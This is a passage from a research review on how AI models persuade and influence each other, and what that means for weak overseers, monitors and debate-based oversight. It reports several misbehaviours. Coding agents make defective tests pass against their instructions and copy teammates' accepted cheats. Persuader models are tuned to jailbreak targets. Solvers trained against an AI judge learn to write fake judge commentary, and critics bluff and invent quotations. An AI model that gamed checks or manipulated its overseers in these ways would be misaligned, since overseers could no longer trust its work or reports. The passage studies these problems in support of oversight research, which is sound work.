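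| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Harmful request from a subordinate | Harmful request from a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Superiors were slightly more persuasive in every model, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. GPT-5 decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and people agreed with it only about 80% of the time. The ranks could also have swayed GPT-5, since it read the same conversations.

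Rank may also change what the persuader writes, because a model playing a principal can argue like one. Vijjini and colleagues reduced this problem by opening the persuasion dialogues with arguments from an existing collection. The gap in persuasion between ranks was usually slightly wider early on than at the end, which fits an effect of rank better than an effect of stronger arguments, though the change was tiny. Instructing GPT-5 to show no such bias closed the gap, but mainly by making the model almost impossible to persuade, as persuasion fell below 2% for both ranks.

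Ability may affect deference more than assigned status does. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the less capable of two models deferred in 78% of trials, regardless of which had the higher status. The more capable model deferred in 37% of trials when it also had the higher status.

### A colleague's accepted shortcut

Coding agents usually see their colleagues' work as well as their names. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this visibility to study *reward hacking*, which means earning a pass by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one defective test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written specially to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they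 could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the defective test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could see the code their teammates had submitted and whether an automated check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That contrast probably overstates the effect. It seems to come from live teams, where nobody assigned agents at random to see a cheat. Teams with no cheat to show may have been working on problems that tempted few agents in the first place. Vaid also ran experiments with planted records, which give a fairer comparison:

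| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example of cheating produced most of the effect. Cheating also spread when nobody had marked the example as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, the share who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

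Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the defective test in all 84 cases when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Using similar tasks, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) also found that neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in any of their 360 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in all 180 of its attempts.

Credit belongs to the particular models rather than the company. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat from a teammate's code in 84.9% of its submissions after seeing ten examples, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted another kind only 18.6% of the time, and Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the first looked like ordinary testing code, whereas the second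 had no visible connection with the task.

Ignorance doesn't explain much of this cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which agents cheated on similar tasks. In 454 of them (97%), the agent had recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. This is evidence that agents can see a problem and go ahead anyway. It is stronger evidence than Robinson's ratings because these agents noted the problem while working.

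### Telling argument, deference and precedent apart

To separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of its source, Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six open models a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked again. Much of what looks like deference to peers may therefore be a reaction to the wrong answer itself. Describing the source as a panel of experts raised the rate further, but merely attributing the answer to a person did not reliably do so.

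The experiments differ in how many causes they leave mixed together:

| Experiment | Reasons | Standing or numbers | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Yes | An adviser's role | None |
| Vijjini and colleagues | Yes | A higher or lower rank | None |
| Soffer and colleagues | No | Seven peers with group labels | Their answers |
| Hu and Qu, speaker removed | No | None | A repeated answer |
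| Vaid, shared record | None beyond the code | A teammate and the system's approval | Working code |
| Ozer and colleagues | A claim that cheating is normal | A teammate | A description, but no code |

Deference has the clearest support, because several experiments keep the answer the same and vary only its source. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) told models how many friends, experts or other LLMs had chosen an answer and gave no reasons. Human experts had more influence than other models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no right answer to defer to. Models that privately preferred one fruit for decorating a room were told that others preferred a different one, and then voted. Four of six models conformed more when the others could see their vote, and five did when the vote would affect their later evaluation.

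A larger group of peers does not necessarily sway a model more. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers often swayed a model no more than five did. In one example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), a model sided with a single peer who argued for a wrong answer in five sentences over several who gave one-sentence reasons for the right one. The model may have responded to the length of the message rather than to its argument.

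Vaid's experiments tested whether a precedent for cheating sways an agent even when no colleague set it. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the cheat coming from a teammate.

Seeing an earlier cheat seems to sway agents partly by showing them a method and partly by signalling that cheating is permitted. Among agents working alone who had seen no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after being told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents in teams who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the earlier cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but most agents still used the method. In another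 experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Argument is the least well-supported explanation for this cheating. When the cheater posted a message in the team chat endorsing the shortcut, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. The code had already influenced the agents, and the endorsement did not add to its effect. A warning from an honest teammate cut the number to 18. In a separate experiment, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record carried no label.

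Ozer and colleagues gave each agent in a team a different task, so that it had no code to copy. A scripted teammate either admitted cheating and called it normal, said it had honestly reported the defective test, or said nothing. The cheating rate was 66.2% after the admission, 55.7% after the honest message and 62.9% after silence. These averages understate the effect on some models, because several others cheated always or never. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 98.3%, 45.0% and 78.3%. Some agents then justified the shortcut as the team's norm, which suggests that they had taken the message as a precedent rather than weighed it as an argument.

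None of these experiments with working agents varied only the quality of the reasons while keeping the recommendation and its source the same. Suttle and Lillis came closer with judges, when they gave the better legal material to only one of two identical advocates. Without a similar test of advisers, the 40-point fall in Robinson's experiments can't be attributed to persuasive argument alone, because an adviser that just named the wrong option might have caused nearly as large a fall.

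The effect of precedent also depends heavily on what stays in the conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A monitor that reviews each action without the earlier conversation should therefore avoid most of this effect, but one that can read its own past approvals may treat an early mistaken approval as grounds for another.

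## Does a stronger model reliably persuade a weaker one?

Scalable oversight has a weaker model check a stronger one. It is most likely to work if models learn to resist bad arguments at least as fast as they learn to make them. If persuasion improves faster, each new generation of agents will be harder to oversee, even for overseers of the same generation. The *capability gap*, the difference in general ability between persuader and target, also matters because it widens when an overseer stays in service while agents improve.

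Most experiments find that weaker models are easier to persuade, with some exceptions. They disagree much more about whether stronger models are better persuaders.

### Refusals and the capability gap

The most detailed attempt to relate success to the capability gap tests whether one model can get another to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran more than 600 pairings of 22 persuaders and 29 targets, from Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's o3. They first retrained the persuaders on about 1,500 harmful examples so that none would refuse. Each persuader then had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using up to four automated methods, and only the best method counted for each pair.

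Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. A persuader's average success rose almost linearly with its score. The highest success rate against a target fell slowly as the target's score rose to about 62%, the best persuader's score, and steeply above that.

If *a* is the persuader's score and *t* the target's, the gap *δ* is

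*δ* = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

For a typical target, the log-odds of success were about 1.73*δ* − 0.79. In percentages, this is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), which gives values such as these:

| Persuader's score | Target's score | Gap *δ* | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 50% | +1 | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 50% | 73.1% | −1 | 7% |

Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that people will find it harder and harder to jailbreak future models. The curve also implies that a model already in service, such as an older overseer, becomes easier to jailbreak whenever a stronger persuader appears.

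Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each target, so only the persuader's score varies within a curve. Each curve therefore shows how much a stronger persuader helps, but not whether a stronger target resists better. The evidence on resistance comes from comparing targets. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which supports the idea that more capable targets are harder to persuade. But four early Llama models were far harder to jailbreak than their scores implied, probably because of their safety training.

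The range of persuaders was also narrow. The closed models served only as targets, and all of them outscored every persuader, so the study never paired two frontier models. Later results suggest that the curve may not hold for such pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 persuaded its own copy in 65% of Nogueira and colleagues' conversations, about twice the rate the curve predicts for equal models. The small persuader in *PsychoPass* also did well against the much larger gpt-oss-120b. These studies used different requests and methods, so they don't refute the curve.

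Three of the four methods used single messages, and the fourth used a conversation. The conversational method did better against the most robust targets, but worse overall than two of the others with the same number of queries.

### Persuading and resisting as separate skills

A persuader can have a high success rate because it is good at persuading or because its targets are easily persuaded. Experimenters can separate these explanations by having each model play both roles against many others. *Persuade Me If You Can*, a 2025 framework by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (separate from the safety-monitor study of almost the same name), did this with models from 2023 and 2024. The claims were 961 opinions and 817 false answers to factual questions. The persuader argued for a claim in one message or in up to four, and the target rated its agreement from 1 to 5 before and after.

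If agreement rises from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*<sub>1</sub>, the score is the share of the possible rise, (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (5 − *s*<sub>0</sub>), so a target that moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67. If agreement falls, the score is the share of the possible fall, expressed as a negative number, (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (*s*<sub>0</sub> − 1). A model's average score as persuader is its effectiveness, and its average score as target is its susceptibility.

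Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were around 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. Although the two persuaded about equally well, GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims than Llama 3.3 70B. The models' ranking by persuasiveness stayed much the same across settings, but their ranking by resistance changed. On questions of opinion, GPT-4o resisted single messages comparatively well, but in longer conversations it was more easily persuaded than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

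The target sometimes persuaded the persuader. In the longer conversations about false claims, the targets' agreement fell when the experimenters reminded them of the original claim at the end. Bozdag and colleagues think that strong targets had already persuaded weak persuaders to stop defending the claim, so the targets had been reporting agreement with a persuader that no longer argued for it. An overseer that argues back could likewise persuade a weaker agent.

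Other studies find that persuasion success varies more between targets than between persuaders. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this for moral dilemmas. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues had seven models persuade one another, three of them with reasoning both on and off. Success rose clearly as the targets became weaker, but changed little with the persuader's strength.

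*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) also found that the listener matters more than the speaker, but it did not find that weaker listeners are easier to persuade. Across its seven open models, a model's size did not predict how well it persuaded others or resisted persuasion, and small models sometimes overturned the judgements of much larger ones. Models whose answers were almost perfectly consistent when they worked alone could be among the easiest to sway, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in Meta's tests of judges. The studies may disagree partly because Zhao and colleagues ranked their models by a mathematics benchmark rather than by size. They also tested factual persuasion only on questions that the target had first answered correctly.

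This is fairly good news for developers, who can choose their overseer but may not know how persuasive the next agent will be. However, the 2026 study found that results depended on the particular pairing, so the best overseer against one agent may not be the best against another.

### What reasoning adds, and what length adds

Reasoning is one of the main ways recent models have improved, so it offers a direct test of whether progress favours the persuader or the target. Zhao and colleagues had persuaders defend wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The target saw either the finished argument alone or the argument and the reasoning the persuader had written beforehand.

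Showing the target the persuader's reasoning raised persuasion by 21 percentage points on average. Switching on the target's own reasoning lowered persuasion by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible, about half the increase from showing it.

Persuaders gained almost nothing from reasoning that the target could not see. Switching it on changed the success of three persuaders by −8.7, −2.4 and +1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have introduced ideas that conflicted with the answer the model had to defend. In this experiment, reasoning favoured the persuader only when the target could read it. This complicates oversight, because an overseer may need to read an agent's reasoning to find out what the agent is doing.

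Better logic explains little of the 21-point gain. In a further test with one pair of 7-billion-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning text with other material:

| Text shown with the argument | Target adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
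| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding alone produced most of the effect, and success rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. Content still mattered, since borrowed reasoning did worse than no reasoning, perhaps because it contradicted the argument.

One extra statement of the answer seems to have been enough, although Zhao and colleagues also credit repetition. In their controls, which kept the total length fixed, stating the conclusion once among the padding gave about 73%, and stating it ten times gave much the same.

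A judge that favours longer arguments could prefer a bad answer with a long defence to a good answer with a short one. A stronger model could also look more persuasive just because it writes more. Comparisons between persuaders should therefore match the length of their messages.

The padding result comes from a single small target model that had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first, so it may not apply to modern judges that reason before answering. The wrong answer was also always option D, and swapping the positions changed the rates, though not the pattern across models. Most of Zhao and colleagues' experiments used a single message, so it is unclear whether a target would notice the padding over several turns.

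### How influence changes along a chain

Agents often pass conclusions on to other agents, so a persuader may not need to talk to its target directly. Zhao and colleagues had one model try to persuade a second, which then argued to a third for whatever answer it held after that exchange.

On factual questions, the intermediary usually weakened the influence or left it unchanged. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B 54.2% of the time directly, but only 19.6% of the time through Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the intermediary could not reproduce the argument well enough. Some of the drop must also come from cases where the intermediary was not persuaded.

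Persuasion through intermediaries worked better for opinions. Llama 3 8B moved the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 towards its assigned position 10.9% of the time directly, 23.5% through one intermediary and 31.7% through two. Swapping the order of those two intermediaries cut the rate to 22.2%, and using three intermediaries gave 21.2%. A weak model may therefore do better by first persuading another model whose restatement suits the final target. The result comes from one starting model and one final target, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that tests of isolated pairs would have missed the effect.

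### OpenAI's persuasion games

OpenAI tested persuasion with two games between models, described in its 2024 safety report (or "system card") for o1. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) reran both in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. In their version of *MakeMePay*, the persuader plays a con artist and the target has $100. They talk for up to ten rounds, and the persuader's score is the average amount the target hands over. In *MakeMeSay*, the persuader has 15 rounds to get the target to say a secret codeword. The persuader must not say the word first, and loses if the target can identify it afterwards.

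Bozdag and colleagues objected that results from such games depend heavily on the scenario and may not apply to ordinary persuasion. The rerun supports them. Across 15 models, the ranking on MakeMeSay correlated with general ability (0.58), while the ranking on MakeMePay showed almost no correlation (−0.04).

Refusals are now a bigger problem for both games. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and gpt-oss-120b refused nearly every game of MakeMePay. A refusal scores zero, so a low score can mean either that a model refused to play a con artist or that it played one badly. The games also don't measure how well different models resist persuasion, because the target was always GPT-4.1-mini.

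### Do stronger models still persuade better?

Studies from 2024 and 2025 generally found that larger models persuaded better. Bozdag and colleagues, for example, found this for single messages, with GPT-4o-mini as an exception. The 2026 results don't support a simple ranking. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first. The average correlation between the rankings from the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found no clear ranking of persuaders among frontier models, because performance varied considerably between settings.

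Part of the reason is that strong models often decline to manipulate. Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. In one of those three, models had to write paragraphs supporting false claims, but GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across all models. The 91% may be inflated if the claims it agreed to argue for were easier to defend, but it suggests that a model with a low score can still be very skilled at manipulation.

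Refusals matter for oversight because a model that refuses to manipulate on request might still manipulate to serve a goal of its own. Panfilov and colleagues removed their persuaders' refusals, which may be one reason they found such a close link between ability and success. Even without refusals, the average agreement between Dementaviciute and colleagues' rankings rose only to 0.34.

How models rank in persuasiveness also depends on whom they are trying to persuade and how the result is scored. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive against a probabilistic simulation of a person than against two language models playing that role. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring debates between students and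 older models such as GPT-4o. Human readers ranked all nine model set-ups above all 13 students, but under formal rules for winning an argument, the models did substantially worse and the students were competitive. A model can therefore get better at sounding convincing without getting better at arguing, and a weak overseer may not be able to tell the difference.

### Why benchmark scores are a poor proxy

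Whether general ability predicts persuasion depends on the task. In tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the correlation between models' general ability and their rankings ranged from 0.90 for changing a target's opinion to −0.57 for defending false claims, where more capable models declined more often. The 0.90 correlation may partly reflect basic competence. In an experiment with human participants by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which Dementaviciute and colleagues cite, larger models lost most of their persuasive advantage after an adjustment for simple things such as staying on topic.

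Benchmarks also miss much of what makes a target resistant, such as safety training and whether the model reasons before it answers. Newer models are not always more resistant. In Meta's tests, GPT-5.4 gave in more often than GPT-5.2. The conference version of *Persuade Me If You Can* states that existing safety evaluations do not capture susceptibility.

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models were generally more persuasive, but targeted training made smaller ones significantly more so. A developer that estimates the risk to an overseer by comparing its benchmark scores with the agent's could therefore miss that training had made the agent unusually persuasive for its general ability.

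## Debate experiments: does hearing both sides protect the judge?

When an agent argues with its overseer, there is normally no one to argue the other side. *AI safety via debate* proposed adding a second model with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. If this works, a developer could protect an easily swayed judge without changing the judge.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The difference in judge accuracy measures the effect of adding an opponent. Some experiments also have the judge answer alone, to test whether hearing arguments helps at all. Judges are usually more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but often no more accurate than when they hear no arguments.

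### When only the debaters had read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Most of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

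The mistakes had different causes in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrongly decided debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage. In 52% of the wrongly decided consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect the first kind of mistake to become rarer and the second more common as debaters and consultants become more skilled. But they found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing.

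*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* did find a clear benefit with AI debaters, on the same kind of question:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The 54% is probably due more to the judge's credulity than to the consultants' skill. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, describes an AI judge from earlier work that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant is right only half the time, such a judge can score at most 60%, because even if it believes every honest consultant, it must also believe 80% of the dishonest ones. Some of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from a weak baseline.

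Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive, by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent did. Judges became less accurate as consultants improved. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same benefit for debaters that learned by competing against themselves, with a judge trained to be better calibrated. These results are the best evidence that more persuasive models can make a judge more accurate when they argue against an opponent.

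In all of these experiments, though, the debaters could help the judge just by finding the right passage. A judge that has already seen the evidence needs help with something other than finding it.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested debate on nine sets of questions. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. In those, everyone had the same material, and the debaters' only advantage was that they were usually more capable than the judge.

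Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Compared with a judge that answered alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and even then the judge did at least as well when it could read the article too. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggest one reason unrelated to debate itself, which is that developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging an argument between two other models may be an unfamiliar task.

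In another version of the experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend. This is closer to an overseer's situation, since an agent usually defends work it thinks is right. Judges believed the consultant just as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued the other side, judges followed the first model's wrong choices much less often and its right choices a little less often. So even where debate doesn't raise accuracy much, it can stop a judge from repeating a stronger model's mistakes.

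*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to debate. On disputed factual claims, debate beat consultancy for human judges and for every kind of model judge. The highest accuracy, 78.5%, came from model judges that played people with particular backgrounds while the debaters knew those backgrounds.

### People and models as judges of the same questions

Carro and colleagues ran the largest comparison of human and AI judges, with 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Before and after each debate, judges picked the statement they thought was true.

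In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if debate had no effect, after a correction for the number of tests:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
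| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Consultancy did not improve the human judges' accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but it made them more confident. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did.

The 16-point gain for people is probably on the high side. The percentages imply that this group had 92 members, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Two other groups read a debate and then discussed it with others. Before the discussion, one had improved by 11 points and the other by 4, and neither change was statistically significant. Across all three groups, people improved by about 10 points, to 59%, which is a real gain but still leaves them wrong on about two questions in five.

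Differences in starting accuracy also make the contrast between people and models hard to interpret. A debate that corrected 40% of a judge's wrong answers and overturned 10% of its right ones would raise accuracy to about 61% for a judge that started at 41%, but lower it to about 83% for one that started at 85%. The people started below 50% because the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers with true and false beliefs about each subject. The larger models started high, probably because their training data included the facts.

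Carro and colleagues also evened out the starting points by instructing model judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the subject. From a start near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7, which is similar to the pooled gain for people. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. Starting accuracy therefore explains some of the difference between people and models, but these three judges did not benefit even when they had plenty of mistakes to correct. (An instruction to believe something is a poor stand-in for a belief, and some judges may just have been following orders.)

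The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show what an opponent can and can't do:

| Claude Sonnet 4's instructed belief | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

A lone consultant talked the judge out of many right answers and some wrong ones. With two debaters, the judge kept nearly all of its right answers, but it also kept its wrong ones. Debate made this judge harder to persuade, which may be good for a monitor that is usually right but is bad for a judge that is settled on a wrong answer and needs correcting.

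Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72% accuracy before the debate to slightly below 50% after it, which is about chance. Its starting accuracy can't explain this drop. The other two small models tested also lost accuracy, though not significantly.

### When a critic helps

A debater can only improve a judge's verdicts if it knows something that the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues tested this on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model then acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the defence.

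The score they used gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of cases that it decided correctly:

| Debater and judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
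| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two it was no better. (The range for the first pairing reflects two versions of the judge's instructions, and the lower figure is the safer one.)

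Elasky and colleagues' two conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, were both missing from the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show the effect of either one alone. A good critic might not help a judge that only summarises what it hears, and a careful judge might do just as well with a mediocre critic or none.

Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced approvals of wrong solutions, which is desirable for a monitor. These fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct solutions changed little. On the programming problems, a second independent advocate did not help as much as the critic, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

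Judges that read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges that also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. If this holds more widely, a developer could get most of the benefit of a long exchange from one critique. However, nobody had trained these critics to win, and a model rewarded for winning may behave very differently.

### What models learn when winning pays

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments so far only ask existing models to argue. Training matters for persuasion because it gives a model thousands of chances to discover what a particular judge will accept. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), which trains a model to produce whatever an AI judge scores highly.

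In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model in training played both the solver and a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short attack on it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

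The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to track progress, except in a third version that trained on the answers directly and so shows roughly the best result available. At their peaks, the three versions solved these shares of new problems:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

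Debate closed 45% of the gap, which is only about two points. The more important difference appeared later in training. With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps it near the peak is more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

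The solver that faced only a judge learned to manipulate it without being told to. It added commentary to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When a critic also took part, the solver did not learn to write fake commentary, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

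The critic also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct work. It learned to point out skipped steps, which was useful, but also to raise unhelpful quibbles about the wording of problems. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will exploit the judge by default unless the rules prevent it. Their remedy was a limit of 50 to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

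They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and the judge became less reliable. Having two models argue against each other doesn't protect the judge if both can benefit from the judge's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Both the solver and the critic then learned to exploit the judge faster. The critic bluffed, invented quotations and claimed errors that did not exist, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique.

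Rebuttals helped here but not in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the critics differed. A critic that has learned to bluff leaves much more to rebut than an honest critic does. The strong judge in the training experiments also gained nothing from a rebuttal, which suggests that rebuttals are useful mainly when the judge can't detect a bluff by itself.

One further test is discouraging. The researchers trained the critic on correct answers in two ways. When it only had to say whether a solution was right, it learned to do so accurately. When it had to convince the judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. The critic could work out the truth but struggled to get a noisy or stubborn judge to accept it.

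These experiments all concern mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning on questions of value or in open-ended research, where developers most need help.

### Style and speaking order

Human judges are not a safe fallback. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 369 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, each read and judged one AI-written debate about who had committed the crime in a short detective story. Both debaters worked from the same facts and neither could invent evidence, but one side's style was enough to produce the 8.6-point shift in verdicts.

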